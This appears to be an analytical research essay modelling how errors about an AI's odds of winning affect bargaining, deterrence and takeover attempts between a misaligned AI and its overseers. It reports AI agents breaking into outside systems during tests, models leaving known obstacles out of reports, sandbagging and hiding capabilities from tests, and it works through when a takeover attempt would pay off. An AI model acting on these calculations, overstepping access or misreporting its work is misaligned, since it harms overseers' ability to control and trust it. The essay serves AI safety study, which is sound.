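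Anthropic missed a serious incident for months. After discovering that models might have had internet access during security exercises, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. The scan had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic noticed them only while gathering material for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

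Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had far more data for a November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

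METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The October review rated the risk low mainly because capabilities were limited, and the faster capabilities grow, the sooner that reason could stop applying.

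### Overestimating power or hostility

Overseers can also overestimate an AI's power or hostility and act needlessly. Suppose they would lose 100 units of value in a takeover, and 10 units if they shut down the AI and lost its work. Shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance of a takeover is above 10%. Overseers who put that chance at 15% when it is 2% would give up 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 2.

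Overseers who overestimate an AI can also concede too much. In the first worked example of bargaining, overseers who put the AI's chance at 0.60 when it was 0.25 would offer up to twice as much as they should.

A third danger is preventive action against an AI overseers expect to grow stronger. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop a shift in power before it happened. He also quotes research suggesting that leaders judge how far ahead a rival will end up by how fast it is rising. Overseers who saw an AI improve rapidly might overestimate its eventual advantage in the same way, and attack a system that could never have defeated them.

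Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes the most direct case that people overstate the danger from AI. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, say that new risks usually look much more like old ones than people admit. They accept that AI is a powerful tool that can do terrible damage, but doubt that AI systems are close to acting on motives of their own. They also say they have no special knowledge of AI, so their argument rests mainly on the history of other alarms.

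The Breakthrough writers and Christiano disagree about an incident during tests by OpenAI, in which AI agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face and took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The Breakthrough writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Both could be right, since the incident is much better evidence of AI agents' abilities than of their motives.

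Researchers at Anthropic have offered a technical reason to expect less hostility from AI. They found that models' mistakes become more inconsistent as tasks get harder, and they predicted that future AI would cause accidents more often than it would consistently pursue a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but not the conclusion. Kinne argues that the researchers' tests, which had known correct answers, cannot show whether a model stays in touch with reality in open-ended work. Inconsistent errors also would not rule out a dangerous attempt, because an AI that pursued a hostile goal in only one run out of a thousand would still look inconsistent on average.

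On present evidence, underestimating AI abilities is the more common mistake, judging by Todd's check of forecasts against results. Nobody can yet check judgments of hostility in the same way, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks in its four break-ins. Overseers could therefore underestimate an AI's power while overestimating its hostility.

### Commercial pressure and lost warnings

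Much of what outsiders know about AI risk comes from the companies that sell AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates, and that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review. It redacted nothing in that review, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. Veto power could still make reviewers more cautious or prevent the public from seeing a less favorable review.

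An AI company has a commercial incentive to convince customers and investors that its models are very capable, and another to convince them and regulators that it can control those models. The first incentive would lead outsiders to overestimate an AI's power, and the second to underestimate its chance of escaping control. Competition also gives companies a reason to believe that continuing development is safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. He may be right, but anyone who holds that view will find evidence for slowing down especially unwelcome.

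The people closest to the evidence sometimes think their employers take it too lightly. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough, and that new rules would not be enough without a change in culture. People who resign in protest are not representative of all staff, but Robinson had been responsible for telling the public about the risks of each major model.

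Warnings can also get lost without anyone hiding them. Suppose three people in turn decide whether to pass on an engineer's warnings. If each passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, only 51% reach senior overseers, who could then believe that the AI is safer than it is.

AI systems are now part of this chain because they report on their own work. Unlike the three people, an AI that leaves out a problem might be leaving out evidence about itself. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. If an AI also left out a fifth of the problems before an engineer saw them, the share that reached the top would fall from 51% to 41%.

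## Whether errors make conflict more or less likely

An AI and its overseers can be badly wrong about the odds and still stay at peace. The political scientist Arthur Stein made this point about states in *When Misperception Matters* (1982). He argued that an error matters only if it changes what somebody does, and that it can then prevent a conflict as well as cause one. He was responding to scholars who often found that leaders had misread an opponent before a war and concluded that the misreading had caused it.

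### Errors that change a decision

Some leaders would make the same choice whatever the other side did, which game theorists call having a dominant strategy. If they misread the opponent, the outcome may surprise them, but their behaviour does not change. Stein's example is the crisis between Japan and the United States in 1940 and 1941. Two other political scientists had argued that each country preferred war to compromise. If so, both would have stood firm even with a perfect understanding of each other.

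Stein is mainly concerned with errors about what the opponent wants, but his test also works for errors about the odds. An AI with a 0.25 chance of success and an attempt threshold of 0.15 will make an attempt whether it estimates its chance correctly or puts it at 0.60. Investigators who later discovered the 0.60 estimate would probably blame it for the attempt, but the AI would have made the attempt even with a correct estimate. If the threshold had been 0.30, the same error would have caused the attempt.

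Stein finds two errors that can lead to an avoidable war when each side's best choice depends on the other's. In the first, a side that would cooperate wrongly believes its opponent is set on fighting, as an AI would if it mistook routine maintenance for the start of a shutdown. In the second, a side looking for an easy gain wrongly expects its opponent to give in rather than fight back, as an AI would if it wrongly expected its overseers to yield to a threat.

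Misperceptions can also prevent conflict. Stein suggests that the Soviet Union may have withdrawn its missiles from Cuba in 1962 because it wrongly believed that the United States was ready to go to war. An AI might likewise hold back from a conflict because it overestimated its overseers' willingness to bear the losses.

Like Jervis, Stein warns that people who study only crises that ended in war will miss the errors that kept the peace. Research on AI incidents has the same problem, because it can show why a system acted but not how many other systems misjudged their situation and did nothing.

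Stein also makes the stronger claim that misperception turns none of the nine types of crisis he examines into a war between adversaries. According to an earlier study, these types cover all the historical cases it analysed. Stein's result assumes that both sides know these nine types are the only possibilities. An AI and its overseers would have no such list, so the claim is a poor guide to how they would behave.

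### Which errors block a deal

The AI from the earlier example has a true 0.25 chance of winning a conflict that would cost each side 0.10 of the prize. As before, no deal exists if its estimate of that chance exceeds the overseers' estimate by more than 0.20, the combined cost of fighting.

Even when a deal exists, the two sides may not find it. Suppose the overseers make one offer and a refusal leads to a fight. They assume the AI shares their estimate of its chance of winning, and they offer the smallest share they think it would accept. The AI accepts an offer that exactly meets its demand.

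| Error | AI's estimate | Overseers' estimate | AI demands at least | Overseers would give at most | Overseers offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Deal |
| AI too optimistic | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Conflict, and no deal exists |
| AI too pessimistic | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Deal |
| Overseers too dismissive | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | Conflict, although a deal exists |
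| Overseers too alarmed | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Deal |
| Both too high | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Deal |

Only two of the five errors lead to conflict. When the AI is too optimistic, the overseers would rather fight than meet its demand. When the overseers are too dismissive, both sides would prefer giving the AI any share between 0.15 and 0.20 to fighting, but the overseers think the AI would settle for nothing, so they offer nothing and expect to keep the whole prize. The fight leaves them with 0.65 on average, whereas an offer of 0.15 would have left them with 0.85.

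Larger losses from fighting would not remove this danger. If each side stood to lose 0.20, both the overseers and the optimistic AI would accept the AI getting a share between 0.40 and 0.45. But the overseers would still misjudge what the AI would accept, and would offer only 0.05.

If the overseers and the AI both overestimate the AI's chance of success, they can still reach a deal, as in the first worked example of bargaining, but the overseers concede more than they need to. A shared underestimate also avoids conflict. If both put the AI's chance at 0.10, the overseers offer nothing and the AI accepts.

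Correcting only one side's error can therefore start a conflict. Suppose both sides initially put the AI's chance of winning at 0.10, and the AI then finds a security flaw and realises that its chance is really 0.25. It now demands 0.15, but its overseers still offer nothing because they have not corrected their own estimate, and the peace ends.

In the table, alarmed overseers keep the peace by offering far more than they need to. They may instead start a fight if they fear what the AI will become. Suppose they correctly put its chance of winning at 0.25 today but wrongly expect it to reach 0.60 next year. A fight now is worth 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.65 to them. If they wait, they expect the AI to demand at least 0.50, leaving them at most 0.50. If they care mostly about the years after that, fighting now looks better to them. The AI could promise to accept 0.15 forever, but they could not enforce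 this once it was stronger. If its chance of winning was never going to rise, they have attacked an AI that would have left them 0.85.

Alarmed overseers are harder for an AI to predict than dismissive ones, because their fear might lead them either to make it a generous offer or to shut it down.

### More attempts, but not always more takeovers

An error that makes an attempt more likely can make a successful takeover less likely, because an AI that acts too early is weaker. Suppose an AI's true chance of success starts at zero and rises by 0.05 each period, and the AI attempts a takeover once it believes its chance has reached 0.50. If its estimates are accurate, it acts in period 10. If it overrates its chance by 0.25, it acts in period 5, when its true chance is 0.25. If it underrates its chance by 0.25, it waits until period 15, when its true chance is 0.75.

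Meanwhile, the overseers have a 10% chance in each period of permanently fixing the problem, perhaps by finding and removing the AI's hostile goals. The overconfident AI makes its attempt only if they fail five times in a row, which has probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Its attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, so the overall chance of a takeover is 0.59 × 0.25, or about 15%.

| | AI overrates its chance by 0.25 | AI is accurate | AI underrates its chance by 0.25 |
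|---|---|---|---|
| Period in which it acts | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| True chance of success at that point | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Chance of an attempt, with 10% fixing | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| Chance of a takeover, with 10% fixing | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Chance of a takeover, with no fixing | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of a takeover, with 20% fixing | 8% | 5% | 3% |

If the overseers never fix anything, every period of delay helps the AI, and the overconfident AI is the least dangerous of the three. At a 10% fixing rate, overconfidence makes a takeover attempt much more likely but a successful takeover slightly less likely. At 20%, delay helps the overseers more than it helps the AI, and the overconfident AI becomes the most dangerous.

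Compared with an accurate estimate, overconfidence by the AI makes a takeover less likely when the chance of a fix is below about 13% per period. Underconfidence makes a takeover less likely when that chance is above about 8%. Between these two rates, either error reduces the risk to humans.

In this example, the overseers' errors affect the chance of a fix. If dismissive overseers do half as much safety work, and the chance of a fix falls from 10% to 5% per period, the chance of a takeover by an AI with accurate beliefs rises from 17% to 30%. At the 10% rate, the AI's own errors change the chance of a takeover by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

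The example rests on several strong assumptions. There is one hostile AI, it makes one attempt, and a failed attempt does no harm and ends the danger. The AI gets stronger at a steady pace, its error never shrinks, and the overseers' chance of a fix stays the same. The AI also does not expect the overseers to fix anything. If it did, it would have a reason to act sooner, because it could lose the opportunity by waiting.

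The reversal between the last two rows does not depend on the exact percentages, which are not forecasts. Whether an AI's overconfidence is good or bad for humans depends on how well the overseers would have used the extra time if the AI had waited. If they would have spent it only on building stronger models, they lose little when an attempt comes early.

### Failed attempts as warnings

Defeating one hostile AI would not stop people from building others, so future risk depends heavily on what people would learn from the attack. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that they would learn enough to prevent a later takeover from succeeding. The title refers to a player in a video of the online game World of Warcraft who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets them all killed. A foolish AI could similarly spoil the plans of more capable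 ones by attacking too soon. In titotal's terms, this would be a warning shot, meaning a failed attack that alerts people to the danger of AI without destroying humanity.

titotal illustrates the argument with simulations. In one, a thousand hostile AI systems each estimate how many years they need to prepare for an 80% chance of victory. The true answer is ten years, and their estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of two years. Because the most optimistic system attacks first, the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years. With only ten systems, it most often comes after about 7.5 years.

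These simulated errors are independent, which makes very early attacks more common. If the thousand errors instead had a correlation of 0.77, the figure Spiro found for forecasts by three older language models, the first attack would come after 6.9 years on average rather than 3.5. That would still usually be too early, but the attacking AI would be much better prepared.

The more capable systems won in only one of titotal's simulations. In that simulation, developers released new systems over 50 years, as the preparation needed for a takeover fell from 100 years to one and the errors in the systems' estimates shrank. The early systems were overconfident but still planned to prepare for decades, and a better system was ready before they were. When the preparation needed started at 70 years instead, the first attack was again premature. titotal considers a 100-year starting point unlikely,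 but concludes that capable systems can win if progress is fast and early errors are small. Progress has since been faster than most forecasters expected.

titotal expects people to react strongly to an AI that deliberately kills. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of stricter airport security, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for much longer than its death toll might suggest. After several failed attacks by AI systems, titotal would expect drastic safety rules or a ban on further development.

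A warning would need to be quite effective to make up for the risk in the attempt itself. In the timing example with no fixing, an accurate hostile AI waits until period 10, when it has a 50% chance of success. Suppose an overconfident AI also makes an attempt in period 5, with a 25% chance of taking over. If nobody would learn anything from its failure, the accurate AI would still make its attempt afterward, and the total chance of a takeover would rise to 62.5%. The overconfident AI makes humans safer only if its failure leads to a lasting fix more than a third of the time.

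The requirement is stricter if the overseers were already making progress. With a 10% chance of a fix in every period, ordinary safety work would remove much of the later danger anyway. A failed attempt would then have to lead to an additional fix roughly 80% of the time for humans to be better off.

### Why a failed attempt might not help

An AI's failed attempt to conquer the world could itself be a catastrophe. In *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world*, McCluskey imagines outcomes ranging from a "fire alarm" that warns people of the danger, to a century of lost progress, to a lifeless Earth. titotal agrees that people who tried and failed to conquer the world have often left many dead.

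When this harm is counted, an overconfident AI can be worse than an accurate one. In the timing example with 10% fixing, the overconfident AI is slightly less likely to take over, but it makes a failed attempt 44% of the time, compared with 17% for the accurate AI. It would do more harm overall if the average failed attempt did more than about a tenth as much harm as a takeover.

People might also draw the wrong conclusion from a weak attack. The AI that is worst at judging its chances may be just as bad at fighting, so its defeat could make later systems look harmless. titotal thinks this would be a serious problem only if there were few hostile systems, because a series of increasingly strong attacks would be hard to ignore. But if AI systems make similar errors, a long series of separate warnings is less likely, because several systems might attack at once, or none might attack until they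 were all much stronger.

Other AI systems could learn from the failure too. Developers train new models on news and technical writing, which would describe how the attempt went wrong and which defences stopped it. A later hostile AI might conclude that it should be less confident. In the timing example with no fixing, replacing an overconfident AI with an accurate one doubles the chance of a takeover, from 25% to 50%. Developers might raise the risk further by removing the hostile systems they caught and leaving those that hid better. But an AI that judged its odds accurately might never act if the overseers improved their defences faster than it grew stronger.

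titotal suggests that one failed attack could prompt other hostile systems already running to attack too, because they would expect a crackdown and might decide that a poor chance now was better than none later. These attacks would also be premature, so they would expose more of the danger, but they would add to the damage.

Competition between developers could weaken the effect of even a clear warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AGI in which a disaster would hurt every developer, whoever caused it. Developers therefore have no new reason to let a rival go first when they learn that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. A developer that believes it is safer than its rival has more reason to hurry. Every developer can believe this at once, which would be overplacement (rating oneself too highly against others). In the model,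 a warning slows the race only if it is severe enough to lead to rules that change what developers stand to gain or lose, such as liability for the harm they cause.

The model may be too pessimistic because it assumes developers care mainly about winning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it plausible that accidents or a public backlash would lead to a slowdown, but notes that a country or company that slows down alone would face strong economic and military pressure not to.

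### The response to the incidents of 2026

Nobody has seen how people respond to a failed takeover attempt, but the security incidents of 2026 offer a partial test of titotal's argument about warnings. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), investigators counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were not trying to seize lasting control, and neither were the Claude models that broke into outside systems during tests. The incidents are still relevant because titotal expects accidents caused by AI systems that don't seek power to serve as warnings too.

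An incident can warn people only if they notice it. OpenAI apparently did not notice the attack while it was happening, according to Reuters sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it five days later. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, a LessWrong post from that month, suggested that there might be similar incidents outsiders had not heard about. Anthropic later discovered four break-ins by its own models, one of them from January, which suggests that this suspicion was reasonable.

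Once the attack was public, people disagreed about what it meant. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists several ways to play it down. OpenAI might have set up its test badly. One could even present the episode as a success for AI in security, since Hugging Face had used another AI to investigate. And AI systems had been finding ways to cheat on tests for years. The post accepts some of this but argues that anyone who sees less than a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point.

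Many security specialists saw a familiar failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends established precautions, such as isolating systems that run code and limiting what machine accounts can do. *We have been warned*, an essay from August, describes experts who blamed "human failure" for a test environment that was too easy to escape. These explanations are compatible with the more worrying one, which concerns what the agents were willing to do. A better test environment would probably have stopped them without changing that. The essay also raises the concern that patching such problems would make the warning easier to miss and leave deeper difficulties for later.

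Public opinion changed little, at least on the one question pollsters asked both before and after. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, a change no larger than the poll's margin of error. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

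About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it, a much weaker measure than the ban that titotal considers possible after repeated attacks.

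It is hard to know how much of this concern came from the incidents. By the time of the September polls, a researcher had publicly left Anthropic over the danger of human extinction, and leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news of those calls. AI became a major issue in the November elections, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Many voters may have been thinking about electricity and water rather than losing control of AI.

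Legislators responded with many proposals but passed few laws. Eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that provided for internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary, Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and Congress has no consensus on what a law should contain (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*).

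The proposals became stronger towards the end of the year. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also give the government emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If an AI's chance of a successful takeover rose by 0.05 every three months, that chance would rise by 0.30 over those 18 months.

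Some of the response to the summer's attacks did not need a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House members from both parties formed a group in November that plans to investigate AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response. California's law requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents took effect in January, before the attacks, so it was not a response to them.

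Less than five months after the Hugging Face attack, political interest in AI safety had grown a lot in the United States, but no new federal law bound developers. This is only weak evidence for or against titotal's expectation that warnings would lead to drastic action, since laws take time and the incidents killed nobody. People would probably react faster to an AI that had deliberately tried to seize power, especially if the attempt had killed people.

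The size of an event may not determine the reaction to it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, another essay from August, argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new and that the puzzle is why it drew attention when earlier signs had not. If timing and publicity are part of the reason, overseers cannot count on even a serious failed attempt to produce the response they would need.

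## Deals and deterrence when beliefs are wrong

Overseers can try to keep a misaligned AI peaceful by making peace worth more to it than a takeover attempt. They can raise what it gets without fighting or what it expects to lose by fighting. Both methods depend on what the AI believes about its odds of winning, so if it misjudges them, either method may require a larger reward or penalty, or may not work at all.

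### Making peace pay

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. A misaligned AI should therefore expect its developer to shut it down or retrain it, which gives the AI a reason to strike first.

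Their model uses illustrative payoffs. If humans and the AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening to punish the AI would add little, because it already expects a shutdown. A legal right not to be shut down would not reliably help either, because it only transfers value from humans to the AI, which would tempt humans to withdraw it later. Trade creates new value. In the model, each enforceable exchange gives each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it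 after a takeover.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later rewards less, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. This is too optimistic, because if the AI values each exchange at 99% of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. For trade to beat an attack, the AI must value each exchange at more than 99.94% of the one before. This is plausible if the two sides trade many times a day, but much less so if they trade once a month.

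Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Suppose long-run trade is worth 6,000 to the AI. It should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. Suppose also that mutual attack is worth 1,000 to the AI because it has an even chance of winning the 2,000 that survives. If the AI wrongly believes its chance of winning is 90%, it expects 1,800 instead, and will trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 36%.

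Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to ignore what it could lose in a conflict, because it would need to be confident of winning quickly, with few losses and almost no risk. But a much weaker AI could mistakenly have the same confidence, and would then be just as uninterested in trade.

Paying the AI directly to cooperate, as Redwood Research and Forethought have considered, faces the same difficulty.

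### The price of an error

Suppose the AI overrates its chance of winning by e, so that it demands at least p + e − cA, while the overseers judge the odds correctly. The belief gap is then e, so a deal exists only if

e ≤ cA + cH

The smallest offer the AI will accept rises by the same amount as the error e. Once e exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting, no offer is acceptable to both. The table assumes that the AI's true chance of winning is 0.25 and that each side loses 0.10 by fighting, so fighting is worth 0.65 to the overseers.

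| AI overrates its chance by | AI demands at least | Left for the overseers | Overseers' gain compared with fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.15 |

With an error of 0.35, the AI demands half the prize and the overseers would rather fight. But they might expect more harm from a conflict, perhaps because many people would die even if they won. If that harm came to 0.40, fighting would be worth only 0.35 to them, and they would do better to hand over 0.50, although an AI with accurate beliefs would have settled for 0.15.

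Overseers rarely know how large the error is, so they might add a margin to their offer. Suppose the AI overrates itself by e with probability q and is otherwise accurate. If the overseers add a margin of e, they give up e every time. If they don't, they face a fight with probability q, and a fight loses them the 0.20 that peace would have saved. The margin is worth adding only if e is less than q × 0.20. For an error of 0.10, q must be above 50%. Overseers who think there is a 40% chance that the AI is overconfident would therefore do better, on average, to leave out the margin and accept a 40% risk of conflict.

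Generous margins also encourage bluffing. If overseers offer more to an AI that seems sure of victory, an AI that judges its chances accurately has a reason to pretend to be sure too.

### Deterring an overconfident AI

Deterrence has to make up for the same error. Suppose the AI gets 0.15 without fighting, its true chance of winning is 0.25, and its expected cost of fighting is 0.10. An AI with accurate beliefs has nothing to gain from fighting, but one that believes its chance is 0.60 expects to get 0.50. To deter it, overseers would have to raise its expected cost to 0.45, an increase of 0.35, which equals e.

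That assumes the AI bears the extra cost whether it wins or loses. A punishment for a failed attempt works less well, because an overconfident AI doesn't expect to fail. It multiplies the penalty by its believed chance of failure, 1 − p − e, so the penalty has to be at least

e / (1 − p − e)

In the example, the required penalty is 0.35/0.40, or 0.875 of the prize. An error of 0.10 would require a penalty of 0.15. An error of 0.50 would require a penalty of 2, or twice the prize, and no penalty for failure can deter an AI that is certain of winning.

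Overseers may have no such penalty available. Salib and Goldstein point out that threats cannot deter an AI with nothing to lose, and that owning property would give it something to lose. This is a good reason to let it own property, but the bargaining model already includes that wealth in s, the peaceful share an AI forfeits if its attempt fails. The wealth raises the attempt threshold through s, so overseers cannot count it again as a penalty.

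An overconfident AI gives more weight to a loss it would suffer after winning than to one it would suffer after failing, because it expects to win. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible system that would automatically destroy resources an AI wants if it took over. They compare it to Russia's "Dead Hand", which could launch nuclear weapons even after the country's leaders were dead. To deter the AI in the example, such a system would need to destroy about 58% of the prize, whereas a penalty for failure would need to equal 88% of it. But the system could go off by accident, and it would harm any humans who survived a takeover. An AI that overrated its abilities might also expect to disable it.

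### Showing the AI its odds

Correcting the AI's belief would take fewer resources than compensating for the error. A secret defence cannot correct that belief, because it lowers the AI's true chance of success without changing the AI's estimate. It therefore helps to defeat an attempt but does not discourage one.

If overseers announce a defence, the AI may suspect a bluff. Suppose an attempt would have a 10% chance of success against overseers with a strong defence and a 60% chance against overseers without one, and the AI will make an attempt if it estimates its chance at above 25%. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the defence exists, so it estimates its overall chance of success at 50%. The announcement alone should not change this estimate, because overseers without the defence could make the same announcement. Suppose the overseers then demonstrate the defence. If bluffing overseers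 could fake the demonstration half the time, the AI's estimate would fall to 43%, and it would still make an attempt. If they could fake it only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall to 24%, just low enough to prevent an attempt.

Convincing demonstrations may also reveal how the defence works and help the AI get around it. Overseers could reduce this risk by showing results but not methods, for example that they caught all fifty staged break-ins. An AI that overrated its own abilities could still conclude that it would not have been caught.

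Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games that involve AI. These would help overseers who are too dismissive. They would help less with an AI that overrates itself, unless it saw the results and believed them. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems broad rights to privacy, because an AI could use privacy to develop new abilities unseen, making its strength harder for overseers to estimate.

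Testing can fail if the AI knows how overseers will use the results. Mohseni models humans who would halt an AI if they recognised that it was highly capable. Suppose continuing is worth 0.50 to the AI, and tests detect concealment 30% of the time. Concealment then succeeds 70% of the time, which makes it worth 0.35 to the AI, and the AI will hide its abilities if the disadvantages of doing so add up to less than that. An aligned AI that values continuing has the same incentive, so concealment would not show that an AI was hostile. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

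Goldstein also suggests building AI systems that analyse data much as humans do, so that both sides reach similar estimates. If this worked, it would close the belief gap even where the estimates were wrong. But human generals already reason alike, and they have often disagreed about who would win. An AI that learned human habits of thought could also learn to overrate its own side.

This remedy also conflicts with another on Goldstein's list, which is to build a wide range of AIs that think in very different ways and so have trouble coordinating against humans. AIs that varied could not all reason like people. Their errors would also be more independent, which makes it more likely that at least one of them badly overrates its chances.

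### Making AI averse to risk

Suppose a risk-averse AI's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the prize is half as good as the whole. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share it would accept instead of gambling on the whole prize, ignoring its costs of fighting.

| AI's believed chance of winning | Risk-neutral AI accepts | Risk-averse AI accepts |
|---|---|---|
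| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Risk aversion greatly reduces what an AI demands for peace when it knows that it would probably lose. It has little effect when the AI thinks victory is nearly certain, because the AI sees almost no risk to avoid. It also doesn't remove the effect of an error about the AI's chances. An AI that mistakes a 0.25 chance of winning for 0.60 raises its demand by 0.30 if it is risk-averse, compared with 0.35 if it is risk-neutral.

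Some evidence suggests that better self-knowledge reduces risky decisions more when models are risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues argue that a modest drop in overconfidence led to a large drop in their models' risky decisions because the models were risk-averse. Newer models are generally closer to risk-neutral, so developers might have to train them deliberately to be cautious.

Distrust can undo much of the benefit, because a promise that the overseers may break is also a gamble. Suppose the AI believes it has a 25% chance of winning and the overseers have a 40% chance of keeping their word. A risk-neutral AI then needs a promise of 0.625, compared with 0.25 if it fully trusted them. The risk-averse AI needs 0.39 instead of 0.06, more than six times as much.

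### Should developers train AI to judge its odds accurately?

An AI that knows its chances of success will make fewer hopeless attempts, but it will also recognise when an attempt is likely to succeed. Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge limits the current risk from several kinds of misaligned behaviour, and warn that calibration could improve quickly.

One of these behaviours is sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately scores below its real ability on a test. To look harmless without raising suspicion, it has to know which questions it can answer. An AI that aims for a score of 50% and expects to get three-quarters of the questions it tries right would try two-thirds of them and fail the rest on purpose. If it gets only half of its serious attempts right, it scores 33%. Barkan and colleagues think that current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to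 notice. Gathering resources and undermining oversight also require an AI to choose when to act, since a failure could expose it.

Correcting an AI's overconfidence is most dangerous if good opportunities for a takeover are coming. Suppose an AI has a plan with a 15% chance of success and will act on any plan it believes has more than a 25% chance. An overconfident AI thinks its chance is 40%, tries, and is caught if it fails. An accurate AI waits for a plan with a 60% chance. If such a plan is sure to appear, accuracy raises the chance of a takeover from 15% to 60%. Accuracy makes a takeover less likely only if the chance that the better plan ever appears is below 25%. As in the example about the timing of an attempt, much depends on how overseers use the extra time.

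Still, there are several reasons to prefer an accurate AI. A failed attempt could kill many people. An accurate AI is also easier to deter and will settle for less, and if overseers judge the odds correctly too, there is always some deal that both sides prefer to fighting, even when the AI is strong. For example, an AI with a 0.60 chance of winning and a loss of 0.10 from fighting would accept 0.50 of what is at stake. That is a large concession, but it leaves the overseers with 0.50, more than the 0.30 they would expect from a fight. Developers also have ordinary reasons to want an AI that can predict when it will fail, because it wastes less of its users' time.

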